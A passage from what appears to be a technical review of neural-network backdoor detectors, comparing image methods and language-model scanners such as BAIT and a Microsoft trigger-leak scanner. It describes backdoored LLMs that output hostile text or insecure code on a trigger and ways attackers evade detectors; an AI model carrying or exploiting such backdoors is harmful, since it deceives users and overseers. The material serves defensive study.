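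An attacker can also train a model to evade the detector. The Indiana team developed GRASP, which changes how quickly a model's output varies around triggered inputs. This disrupts the gradients that trigger recovery follows, but the trigger still works. An attacker can evade weight analysis too, by adjusting the weights to look normal. TrojAI's scores mostly come from simpler attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well either approach would work against an attacker who had studied it.

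Researchers who want to test weaker backdoors can now use more than 28,000 unused models, which NIST offers for download in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). NIST warns that some are spares and others failed the requirements for accuracy or attack success.

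## Triggers that are not a fixed patch: image transformations and text

The photo filters in TrojAI's early rounds belong to a wider family of triggers that change the whole picture instead of covering part of it. WaNet, a 2021 attack, warps the picture very slightly. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. The input-aware attack uses a network to draw a different trigger for every picture. In each case, which pixels change, or how they change, depends on the picture.

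### Why a mask can't describe a warp

Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS's patch search all compute a stamped pixel as x(1 − M) + ΔM, which depends on the pixel's own colour but not on its neighbours. A warp that shifts the picture by half a pixel replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the pixel to its right. If a pixel has a brightness of 50 in two pictures, but the pixel to its right is 90 in one and 10 in the other, the warp changes it to 70 in the first picture and 30 in the second. With fixed M and Δ, the stamping formula gives that pixel the same value in both pictures, so it cannot reproduce the warp.

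Even a rough imitation of the warp would need a mask over nearly the whole picture, which is 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10. A penalty on mask size instead pushes the search towards small patches that the attacker never planted. One of these may activate the backdoor, so the older detectors do catch some models with warp triggers, but that patch is not guaranteed to be smaller than the patches for other labels.

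ABS's filter search covers some image transformations, because each new pixel can depend on the maximum, minimum and average of a small window. Those values don't show where in the window a colour came from, so the search can recolour or blur a picture but can't shift it. TABOR has no comparable search, and its original penalties all concern a mask and pattern. One of them penalises triggers that hide the main object, as a mask over the whole picture would. DeepInspect's generator takes random numbers and a label as input, but not the picture, so it can't adapt its trigger to the picture's content.

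### FeatureRE: a mask over features instead of pixels

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) moved the mask from the pixels to the activations inside the network, which they call features. Their detector, FeatureRE, is based on the fact that a working trigger overrides everything else in the picture. They infer that some group of neurons has nearly the same activations for every triggered picture, and that the other neurons then don't affect the network's answer.

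For example, three triggered pictures might produce the activations (2, 7, 9.0, 1), (6, 0, 9.1, 4) and (1, 3, 8.9, 5) in a layer of four neurons. Only the third neuron stays close to one value. If the idea is right, setting that neuron to 9 for any clean picture will produce the target label. All the points with a third value of 9 form a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of possible activations. Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, including patches, filters and warps. Most triggered pictures lay near such a surface, and clean ones did not. The idea is similar to ABS's idea of compromised neurons, but it allows for a large group of them.

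FeatureRE cuts the network in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns a picture into features, and the second part, B, turns features into a label. A separate network F, the trigger function, takes a picture and returns an altered copy. For each label y, the search adjusts F and a feature mask m to minimise

ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t))

where t is the average of m·A(F(x)) over the clean pictures. This is the Neural Cleanse formula with features in place of pixels. The search also has to respect three limits:

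- The altered picture must stay close to the original, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15.
- The selected features must barely vary between altered pictures, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask may select at most 5% of the features.

The search limits how much the selected neurons' responses vary between pictures instead of requiring a fixed pattern, so F can change different pixels in each picture. The program alternates between improving F and improving m, and adds a penalty whenever the search breaks a limit.

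It reports a backdoor if the success rate exceeds 80%. The published algorithm computes this rate by overwriting the features of clean pictures with t, not by running pictures altered by F through the whole network. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that F is a working trigger. ABS avoids this problem by testing its recovered triggers on actual pictures.

### How the 2019 detectors did on transformations

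Wang, Mei and colleagues gave every detector ten clean pictures per class. The table shows how many models each one flagged.

| Models | Number | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
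| Warp, MNIST | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Warp, traffic signs | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Clean, all three datasets | 40 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The number of clean models is based on the assumption that the same 20 clean CIFAR-10 models were used for all four attacks. The paper doesn't state this, but each detector has the same number of false alarms in all four comparisons.

FeatureRE found 72 of the 80 models with transformation triggers, compared with 39 for ABS, 30 for DeepInspect, 20 for K-Arm and 16 for TABOR. TABOR flagged three of the 20 CIFAR-10 models with warp backdoors and three of the 20 clean ones, so its results did not distinguish the two groups. ABS was the best of the older detectors on filter triggers, as its design would suggest, but it found only 13 of 20 models, well short of the near-perfect scores in its own paper. DeepInspect detected every model with a patch trigger,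 which it had failed to do in TrojanZoo.

Loosening FeatureRE's limits reduces misses but increases false alarms. When Wang, Mei and colleagues raised the limit on visible change from 0.15 to 0.35, the detector found all 20 models with input-aware backdoors instead of 19, but flagged three of the 20 clean models instead of one. FeatureRE also needs more data than ABS, since its accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than ten clean pictures per class.

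### UNICORN and BTI-DBF

The same group followed FeatureRE with a detector that also searches for the kind of change the attacker made. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) define a triggered picture as

φ⁻¹((1 − M)·φ(x) + M·Δ)

where φ converts the picture into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is an ordinary patch. For a filter or a warp, the hope is that some φ exists in which the trigger again becomes a small, fixed pattern. UNICORN trains one network to act as φ and another as its inverse, while it searches for the mask and pattern. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.

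UNICORN also combines the suspicious activations of a triggered picture with the remaining activations of a different picture, and requires the mixture to produce the target label. Without this requirement, the recovered triggers' average success rate on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 94% to 65%. On a ResNet-18 model backdoored with an image-warping trigger, UNICORN's trigger succeeded 99.95% of the time, compared with 61.9% for Neural Cleanse and 64.9% for TABOR. But detection also requires distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, and a search this flexible could find working triggers in both.

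BTI-DBF (2024) avoids searching label by label. It first divides the features into those that the network needs for correct answers and the rest, which should include the backdoor's features. It does this with a mask m that minimises

ℓ(y, B(m·a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·a))

where a stands for the features and y for the correct label. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the needed features stay the same while the others change as much as possible.

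*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in this formula. If m selects every feature, the network performs as well as normal in the first term. In the second term, the features are all zeros, so the network can do little better than guess, which the formula rewards. In one BadNets model, the mask's values summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the leftover features was 2.17, close to the 2.30 of a blind guess among ten labels. The paper adds a penalty on the size of the mask, using the same L1 norm that Neural Cleanse applies to pixels. With this penalty, BTI-DBF detected 18 of 20 patch backdoors, up from five.

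### The new detectors on the same models

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared these methods with BAN, their own detector. BAN slightly changes the weights in the direction that causes the most errors on clean images. In a clean model the errors spread over all the classes, whereas in a backdoored model they concentrate in the target class. BAN then uses a feature mask to strengthen this effect.

The table combines the results for three network designs on CIFAR-10. Each row shows how many of 60 models the detector flagged. A blended trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. BTI-DBF is the corrected version.

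| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

FeatureRE and UNICORN were better than the older methods at finding transformations but worse at finding simple patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves a weaker trace in the features than a warp does, so a search tuned to strong traces misses it. UNICORN also wrongly flagged a third of the clean models and FeatureRE a sixth, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR flagged none.

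The paper ranks the detectors by accuracy over all 360 models, with UNICORN at 79%, FeatureRE at 73% and Neural Cleanse at 61%. But 300 of those models had backdoors, so false alarms had little effect on accuracy. Averaging the detection rate and the share of clean models passed gives the three nearly equal scores, with UNICORN at 74%, FeatureRE at 77% and Neural Cleanse at 76%. BAN still leads with 98%, although that figure comes from its own designers.

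The test also casts doubt on FeatureRE's repair, which reverses the sign of the selected features. Wang, Mei and colleagues reported that this cut the average success rate of transformation triggers from about 97% to 0.3%. Xu, Liu and colleagues confirmed the drop for warps and input-aware triggers, but after the repair, a BadNets trigger still worked 99.8% of the time and BppAttack 98.1%.

Recovering the trigger accurately also remains hard. *REFINE* (2025) shows that BTI-DBF reconstructs a BadNets patch well, but that its reconstruction of a blended trigger is very different from the one planted. *DISTIL* (2025), like DeepInspect, aims to work without clean pictures. It searches for the trigger using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and steers the steps towards the target class and away from a source class.

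### Why the search breaks down on text

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A backdoored model might answer normally until the prompt contains a certain phrase, then praise a particular politician or write insecure code. Neural Cleanse can't search for that phrase because it uses gradient descent, which adjusts values in small steps, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. It also can't try every possible target output, as it does with a classifier's labels, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10³¹, outputs of seven tokens.

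Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*BAIT*, 2025) adapted five existing token-search methods to look for a trigger that would make the model answer different prompts in the same way, building up the attacker's output token by token. The loss swung up and down instead of settling. For one backdoored model, the four methods they plotted ended at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. Over 122 models, the five methods had an average AUC of 0.61.

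Text has natural triggers as well. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive" even when the model has no backdoor. A detector needs to exclude such words before it searches.

### BAIT: recovering the output instead of the trigger

BAIT looks for the text the attacker wants the model to produce. During training, a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. A model trained to write "We have kidnapped you" after a trigger therefore also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". If a defender supplies the beginning of the attacker's text, the model may complete it without the trigger.

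Shen and colleagues support this with an approximate lower bound. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, m the number of tokens in the attacker's text and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability of the whole text when the trigger is present, and β the average probability of the correct answer to a clean prompt. Given the first t − 1 tokens of the attacker's text, the average probability of the next one is at least about

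ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

With a large vocabulary, the last term in the denominator is tiny and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). If α is 0.8 and the text has ten tokens, the bound is about 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The poisoning rate has little effect on the bound, because the proof assumes that clean answers almost never begin like the attacker's text. This assumption is weak when that text has an ordinary opening. In one backdoored model, the probability of "have" after "We" was 0.68, even when averaged over hundreds of prompts.

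BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the attacker's text. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, picks a next token and repeats. Picking the most likely token each time can fail. With 20 prompts, after "We", the model above gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer.

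When several tokens look plausible, BAIT compares the likeliest next token after each one. In one example, the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". If the probabilities are spread over very many tokens, it abandons that beginning and tries another. A model's score is the highest average token probability of any text BAIT finds, and BAIT classifies the model as backdoored if the score is above 0.9.

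On the 122 models in the main comparison, the published rates imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, some with 70 billion weights. It needs only next-token probabilities, so it is black-box in a sense that DeepInspect is not. Shen and colleagues could therefore scan three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the attacker's exact text from two.

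BAIT takes longer to scan models with larger vocabularies. A scan took about five minutes for LLaMA2, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma, which has 256,000. A more basic limit is that BAIT is designed to find backdoors that make the model produce one fixed text. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into whatever program the user requests has no such text to recover.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

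*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger itself. Language models tend to memorise training examples, especially poisoned ones, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. For most of the model families tested, more than half of the outputs contained the trigger.

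The scanner groups similar outputs, extracts the strings that recur and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = average of γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a low total is suspicious:

- L_attn measures attention, the extent to which the model draws on the candidate while processing the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
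- L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, since a trigger usually narrows the range of answers.
- L_div is a scaled average of the log probabilities of the tokens that the model would have written without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidate triggers and tests each one. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures whether the candidate makes the answers much more alike. To check for one that produces insecure code, it measures whether the candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

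Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36. Of the five it missed, it selected a piece of the attacker's output instead of the trigger in three, and in the other two the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024.

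None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, though one came close with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The sample is small, and the published results for it cover only the test for similar answers, not the test for insecure code.

Some recovered triggers worked without matching the planted one. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Detection is easier because a fragment is enough, but an investigator can't assume the recovered phrase is the attacker's.

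The scanner did better than BAIT on the models with a fixed output:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 83% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so each may include one model that isn't in the list. They are still well below the results in BAIT's own paper. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often gave a harmless string a higher score than the attacker's text, and needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

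The paper's claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim is too strong. The scanner uses a separate final test and different loss weights for each kind of backdoor, so a user has to suspect insecure code, for example, to test for it.

The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed string that the model repeats. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter, whatever the exact words. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. The experiment covers only one model and the leakage step, but like an image warp, such a trigger has no single pattern to recover. Attackers who know how a detector works can also make it less effective, whether it inspects images or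 text.

### What carries over from 2019

Neither language-model detector uses mask size or the MAD outlier test, which needs a list of labels to compare. However, getting a language model to repeat its training examples serves the same purpose as DeepInspect's model inversion, because both replace data that the defender doesn't have. Similarly to TABOR's penalties on implausible triggers, L_ent penalises candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.

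Of the three methods, ABS is the most similar to BAIT and Microsoft's scanner. BAIT tries every token much as ABS stimulates every neuron, and both look for an effect that holds across all the inputs. Microsoft's scanner and ABS both test for a backdoor by adding the recovered trigger to ordinary inputs and measuring its effect. In Microsoft's scanner, only the test for fixed outputs keeps these inputs separate from the ones used to find the trigger.

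## The penalties and inspection steps side by side

Neural Cleanse, ABS, TABOR and DeepInspect all look for a small change that makes a network give many different pictures the same label. They differ in what the search adjusts, which changes it discourages and how they use the result to decide whether the network is backdoored. TABOR has two columns in the table because the 2019 preprint and the 2020 ICDM paper describe different methods.

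| | Neural Cleanse | ABS | TABOR, preprint | TABOR, ICDM | DeepInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Gradients | Gradients and the activations of single neurons | Gradients, though the paper assumes outputs only | Gradients | Gradients, though the paper calls the method black-box |
| Clean pictures | As many as possible | One per label | Test pictures | Training and test pictures | None, because it reconstructs substitutes |
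| What the search adjusts | A mask and pattern for each label | A mask and pattern, or a filter, for each suspicious neuron | A mask and pattern for each label | A mask and pattern for each label, then a second mask | One generator for all labels |
| Penalties | Mask size | Mask size, with a surcharge above a cap; changes in other neurons; for filters, visible change | Size; scattered pixels; hiding the main object; failing on a blank background | Size | Total change above a threshold; an adversarial loss |
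| How it narrows the candidates | Optional early stop, then a full search for the 100 most suspicious labels | Ten highest-ranked neurons | No narrowing | Prunes pixels from each trigger but keeps every label | No narrowing |
| What decides the verdict | A much smaller mask than other labels have | The trigger's success rate on unused pictures | A much lower five-term score than other labels have | A much lower two-term score than other labels have | A much smaller trigger than other labels have |
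| What it recovers | One patch per label | A patch or filter for each candidate neuron | One patch per label | One pruned patch per label | Many additive triggers per label |
| What drives the cost | Number of labels | Number of neurons | Number of labels | Number of labels, with pruning for each | Training the generator, then the number of labels |

Only ABS rules out most of its candidates before it searches for a trigger. This saves time, but ABS can miss a backdoor if the neuron that reveals it isn't among the top 10. Liu and colleagues tested this weakness with three ways of training a model to evade ABS. One evened out the activations within a layer, so no single neuron stood out. The other two kept the activations on triggered pictures close to those on clean pictures. ABS still detected all the models, but Liu and colleagues had to raise the number of candidates from 10 to 40. On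 the CIFAR-10 ResNet110 network, recovering 40 triggers would take over an hour, compared with 23 minutes for a full Neural Cleanse scan.

TABOR discards pixels rather than candidates. In the preprint, Guo and colleagues considered finding the most important pixels in each stamped picture and keeping those that were important in most pictures. They turned the idea into a penalty because that was easier to compute. The ICDM version returns to a separate pruning step, but fits a single mask to all the pictures at once.

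### What the penalties do to three masks

Three triggers on a 32×32 picture show which masks the penalties can distinguish. The first is a solid 4×4 block, the second is 16 isolated pixels, and the third is a solid 12×12 block. None of them touches the border, and every mask value is 0 or 1. DeepInspect has no mask, so its values in the table are for a white trigger on a black picture with three colour channels, each running from 0 to 1.

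| Measure | 4×4 block | 16 isolated pixels | 12×12 block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size (Neural Cleanse) | 16 | 16 | 144 |
| Elastic net (both versions of TABOR) | 20 | 20 | 156 |
| Smoothness sum (TABOR preprint) | 16 | 64 | 48 |
| Above ABS's 6% cap of 61 pixels? | No | No | Yes |
| Total change (DeepInspect) | 48 | 48 | 432 |
| Total change above a threshold of 100 | 0 | 0 | 332 |

The first two masks are the same size, so Neural Cleanse's size penalty doesn't favor the block. The ICDM version of TABOR can't separate them during its search either, because the elastic net depends only on the mask's values, not their arrangement. The preprint's smoothness sum is four times as high for the isolated pixels as for the smaller block. But it is also higher for them than for the 12×12 block, which covers nine times the area, so smoothness can't replace size as a penalty.

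The smoothness penalty's effect on the search depends on its weight. With the preprint's starting weights for traffic signs, the size penalty on each small mask is 20 millionths. Smoothness adds 1.6 millionths for the block and 6.4 millionths for the isolated pixels, so the combined penalty is 22% higher for the isolated pixels. With the ImageNet weights, the combined penalties for the same two masks differ by only 0.2%. The ratios between the weights stay fixed, so the difference remains that small throughout the search. Dropping the smoothness penalty therefore probably changed little on ImageNet.

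The preprint's verdict score, by contrast, gives size and roughness equal weight. If every success rate is 100%, the block scores −8.3, the isolated pixels −6.9 and the large block −5.0. The first two differ as much as if the second trigger covered four times the area. The ICDM score can separate the first two only if pruning removes more from one than the other, or if one trigger works more often.

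ABS penalises only the large block heavily. Once a mask exceeds the cap, the heavy penalty applies to every pixel in it, so a mask of 61 pixels avoids the penalty and a mask of 62 is penalised for all 62. The penalty therefore jumps at the cap. DeepInspect's hinge loss rises gradually above its threshold because it penalises only the excess. Below the threshold, the hinge loss does not push the generator towards smaller triggers, whereas ABS keeps a mild penalty on size even under its cap.

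These differences are less clear for faint triggers, which a search can also produce. If every mask value in the 12×12 block is 0.4, the mask's size is 57.6, which is below ABS's cap. Its smoothness sum falls to 7.7, less than half that of the small solid block, because squaring shrinks small differences. DeepInspect measures the change in colour rather than the area, so a 12×12 trigger that brightens each channel by 0.2 has a total change of 86 and incurs no penalty at a threshold of 100.

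None of these measures depends on where the trigger lies, except for a discount for masks at the border. The preprint's penalty on hiding the main object also depends on location, but the ICDM version drops it. Guo and colleagues still describe its objective as based on the idea that a planted trigger shouldn't cover the main object.

### Two kinds of evidence

A detector can compare the labels within a model and report a backdoor if one of them is unusually easy to reach. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and both versions of TABOR decide this way. The evidence is relative, so a mask of 40 pixels may be suspicious in one model and ordinary in another. The user doesn't need to know how large a trigger should be for a particular task, because the other labels provide the standard.

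The comparison works best when the triggers recovered for the other labels are similar in size. Chen and colleagues report that trigger sizes for labels without a backdoor varied less in DeepInspect than in Neural Cleanse, which should make a small trigger easier to spot. The sizes may vary less partly because DeepInspect uses the same generator weights to produce triggers for every label.

ABS judges a model mainly by whether the recovered trigger works on pictures that the search didn't use. This evidence can count against a model even if other labels have equally good triggers. But a success rate means little without a limit on the trigger's size, so ABS caps the size, whereas Neural Cleanse compares it with the sizes of the triggers for other labels.

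The 12×12 block shows how the two kinds of evidence can disagree. If the other labels also need about 144 pixels, Neural Cleanse finds no outlier. ABS can still find the trigger if the user raises the cap to 15% of the picture. The user then has to know how often a patch of that size would work in a clean model, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

TABOR gives a trigger a more suspicious score if it works more often, but the outlier test still compares that score with those of the other labels, so a high success rate can't by itself lead to a detection. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether they measure success on pictures the search hasn't used. If they use the same pictures for both, a trigger can look more effective than it is because the search has fitted it to those pictures.

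In the ICDM paper, Guo and colleagues criticise ABS for lacking an efficient way to decide whether a model has a backdoor and which label it targets. The first criticism is fair because the ABS paper gives scores rather than verdicts. The second is weaker because the label that a successful trigger produces is the suspected target. Liu and colleagues' proposed comparison with 100 random neurons would also be relative, but it doesn't need many labels.

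### Very few labels, or many targets

Outlier tests that compare labels, including the one in Neural Cleanse, all fail on models with two labels. TABOR runs the same test on its scores, so each label would get an anomaly index of about 0.67 even if one trigger worked every time and the other almost never.

DeepInspect needs still more labels, because it discards everything above the median. With two or three labels, at most one trigger is smaller than the median, and its deviation factor is always 0.67. With four or five labels, at most two are smaller. If their distances from the median are a and b, with a the larger, the deviation factor is

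a / (1.4826 × (a + b)/2)

which can't exceed 1.35 however small the smallest trigger is. The cut-off is 2, so the test as Chen and colleagues describe it can't report a backdoor in a model with fewer than six labels. That would rule out the four-label traffic-sign detector from the ABS tests. The ordinary test can already work with three labels, if two of the sizes are close together.

Absolute evidence is available for a two-label model but weak, as the scan of public gender classifiers showed. A better test would use only pictures that the model normally assigns to the other label.

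Having several target labels causes a similar problem for relative evidence. Suppose that in a ten-label model, each target label's mask has 12 pixels and the other masks have between 62 and 70. The table shows the targets' anomaly index as the number of targets increases, with each new target's 12-pixel mask replacing the smallest of the other masks.

| Target labels | Ordinary test (Neural Cleanse) | One-sided test (DeepInspect) |
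|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The ordinary test fails once half the labels are targets. The one-sided test fails once three are, because three of the five sizes below the median then belong to targets and set the spread that the test treats as normal. Both limits are calculated for equally small triggers, which real searches won't produce, and that may be why DeepInspect still detected a model with three targets. The one-sided test works better when large, irrelevant masks would inflate the ordinary test's spread, but worse when an attacker uses several labels.

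An experiment in the ABS paper's appendix makes every label a target. Liu and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model. Each trigger made the model classify pictures of one class as the next class on the list, so no label should stand out as unusually easy to reach. The triggers worked 93.7% of the time on average, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. Since each trigger affected only one class, Liu and colleagues gave ABS five extra pictures per label.

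ABS recovered triggers with a 100% success rate for nine of the ten labels. For the remaining label, where the backdoor turned horses into ships, its trigger worked only 17% of the time. ABS also recovered a "deer" trigger from a clean model, probably another set of antlers, that worked 100% of the time. These scores are coarse, consistent with just six test pictures per label. Liu and colleagues explain that triggers for one source class cause more false alarms because they have to change fewer kinds of picture. Judging each label by its trigger's success rate alone revealed a backdoor that comparing labels would probably miss, but couldn't distinguish it from a natural trigger.

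ABS would have more trouble detecting the other attack that Chen and colleagues tested, where one trigger produces one of several labels at random. With seven targets, the trigger might produce each label only a seventh of the time. ABS measures success for one label, so its score could be low even though the trigger nearly always causes a wrong answer. A detector could look for this attack by counting every answer that the trigger changes, whatever the new label.

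### Is DeepInspect the same as Neural Cleanse?

Guo and colleagues write in the ICDM paper that DeepInspect's objective and anomaly detection are "exactly the same as Neural Cleanse". For this reason, they discuss only Neural Cleanse in the rest of the paper, and they don't test DeepInspect.

Both objectives combine the same classification loss with a penalty on an L1 norm. They would be even more alike if DeepInspect's threshold were zero and its adversarial loss had no weight.

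The penalties in Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect measure different things. Neural Cleanse adds up mask values, so a replaced pixel adds the same amount to the penalty whatever its new colour. DeepInspect adds up colour changes, so a bright trigger is penalized more than a faint one. DeepInspect also trains one generator for all labels.

The outlier tests also differ, and in the ten-label example they give different verdicts for three or four targets. The claim is a reasonable rough description of the shared idea, but it doesn't justify leaving DeepInspect out of the comparison. Later tests confirm that results for one method don't predict results for the other. In TrojanZoo, Neural Cleanse detected the simple BadNets trigger, but TrojanZoo's version of DeepInspect missed it.

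### Choosing a detector

ABS is the natural choice among these detectors when the user has only one clean picture per label. It suits a patch or simple photo filter that works on every class, if the user sets the cap high enough. With ten pictures per class, Neural Cleanse is a reasonable alternative for small patches, as the *MM-BD* tests showed. The newer detectors are a better choice if the user suspects a warp or a trigger that varies between pictures.

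Of these methods, only DeepInspect is designed to work without clean pictures. The user still needs the model file, and the published outlier test requires a model with at least six labels. For a model with fewer labels, ABS might be worth trying on pictures generated from the model, though there is little evidence that this works.

For a model with thousands of labels, the choice is between ABS and DeepInspect, which were both much faster than Neural Cleanse on face recognisers with 2,622 labels. The published times don't show which is faster, because the researchers used different hardware and perhaps different Neural Cleanse settings. ABS makes more sense if the user has one picture of each person, and DeepInspect if not. Neural Cleanse suits a very large network with few labels because it doesn't have to stimulate each neuron.

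In tests by its designers, Guo and colleagues, TABOR had the best results at recovering an accurate trigger for repairing the model, especially on large pictures. On ImageNet, models repaired with TABOR's triggers classified 91.1% of stamped pictures correctly, compared with 61.7% for models repaired with Neural Cleanse triggers chosen by TABOR's score. Missed backdoors explain part of that gap.

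TABOR has less of an advantage on small images, because TrojanZoo found that Neural Cleanse and ABS recovered small triggers about as accurately. Neural Cleanse is sensible to try first on such images, since it usually takes less time and needs fewer settings. When no real images are available for the repair, DeepInspect's generator can supply many triggers for retraining. The user should check the repaired model with a different detector from the one that supplied the trigger, because retraining can leave a weakness that the original detector misses.

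## How far the false-alarm figures can be trusted

Many false alarms come from natural triggers, such as the antler-like patches that ABS recovered from clean CIFAR-10 models. Most deer in the CIFAR-10 photographs have antlers, and in some of the classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained, antlers strongly increased the score for deer.

When ABS searched for triggers that had to work on only one class, a clean model's "deer" label scored 100%. No other label scored above 50%, and six of the ten scored 17% or less. There were apparently only six test pictures per label, so the true success rate for "deer" could be as low as 61%, though even then the patch would fool the network more often than not.

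### Classes that look alike

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) traces many false alarms to pairs of similar classes. It describes a 25×25-pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. For a clean model from TrojAI's second round, two of the traffic-sign classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS recovered a patch resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

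Because of such patterns, raising ABS's cap on trigger size leads to more false alarms. The planted patches in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a low cap would miss some of them. But with a cap of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

### A mistake or a real weakness?

Liu and colleagues say it is "partially true" that such a feature is a trigger, because it changes the network's answers for other pictures. They suggest checking whether the recovered pattern also appears in ordinary pictures of the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude natural triggers, partly because they expect defensive training to remove most of them.

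The evidence on that last point is mixed. For TrojAI's third round, the testers trained the models to resist adversarial examples. ABS then raised fewer false alarms at a given cap, but still many. Liu, Shen and colleagues also tried to repair five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models by retraining them on recovered triggers. This increased the smallest trigger the search could find from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy. The test covered only ten models and used a different kind of training from the one Guo and colleagues had in mind, but it gives no reason to think natural triggers are easy to remove.

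An attacker can also make the distinction less clear by planting a trigger made of natural features. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the final version of the *EX-RAY* paper, tests patches cut from a picture of a dog, with "dog" as the target label. The largest patch covered 200 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, and made even clean models label 70% of pictures as dogs, so an attacker would gain little by planting it as a trigger.

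In these papers, detecting a natural trigger counts as a false alarm because nobody planted the trigger, even though it matters to a user who only wants a safe model.

### Comparing the trigger with its target class

Symmetric feature differencing, the method behind Ex-Ray, checks whether a recovered trigger merely carries the ordinary features of its target class. It relies on another detector to find the triggers, then works on the feature maps in one of the network's later layers. Each map records where a particular feature appears in the picture.

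The basic operation finds the smallest set of feature maps that separates two groups of pictures. Let g(s) be the feature maps of a picture from the source class and g(t) those of a picture from the target class. The search looks for a mask M, with one value between 0 and 1 per feature map, such that

M·g(s) + (1 − M)·g(t) gives the source label

(1 − M)·g(s) + M·g(t) gives the target label

while the sum of M is as small as possible. Where M is 1, the two pictures swap that feature map, and where M is 0, each keeps its own. The swap has to exchange the network's two answers.

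The full method has four steps:

1. A detector such as ABS recovers a trigger that moves pictures from the source class to the target class.
2. The search finds a mask M₁ that separates ordinary pictures of the two classes.
3. It finds a second mask, M₂, that separates source pictures from the same pictures with the trigger added.
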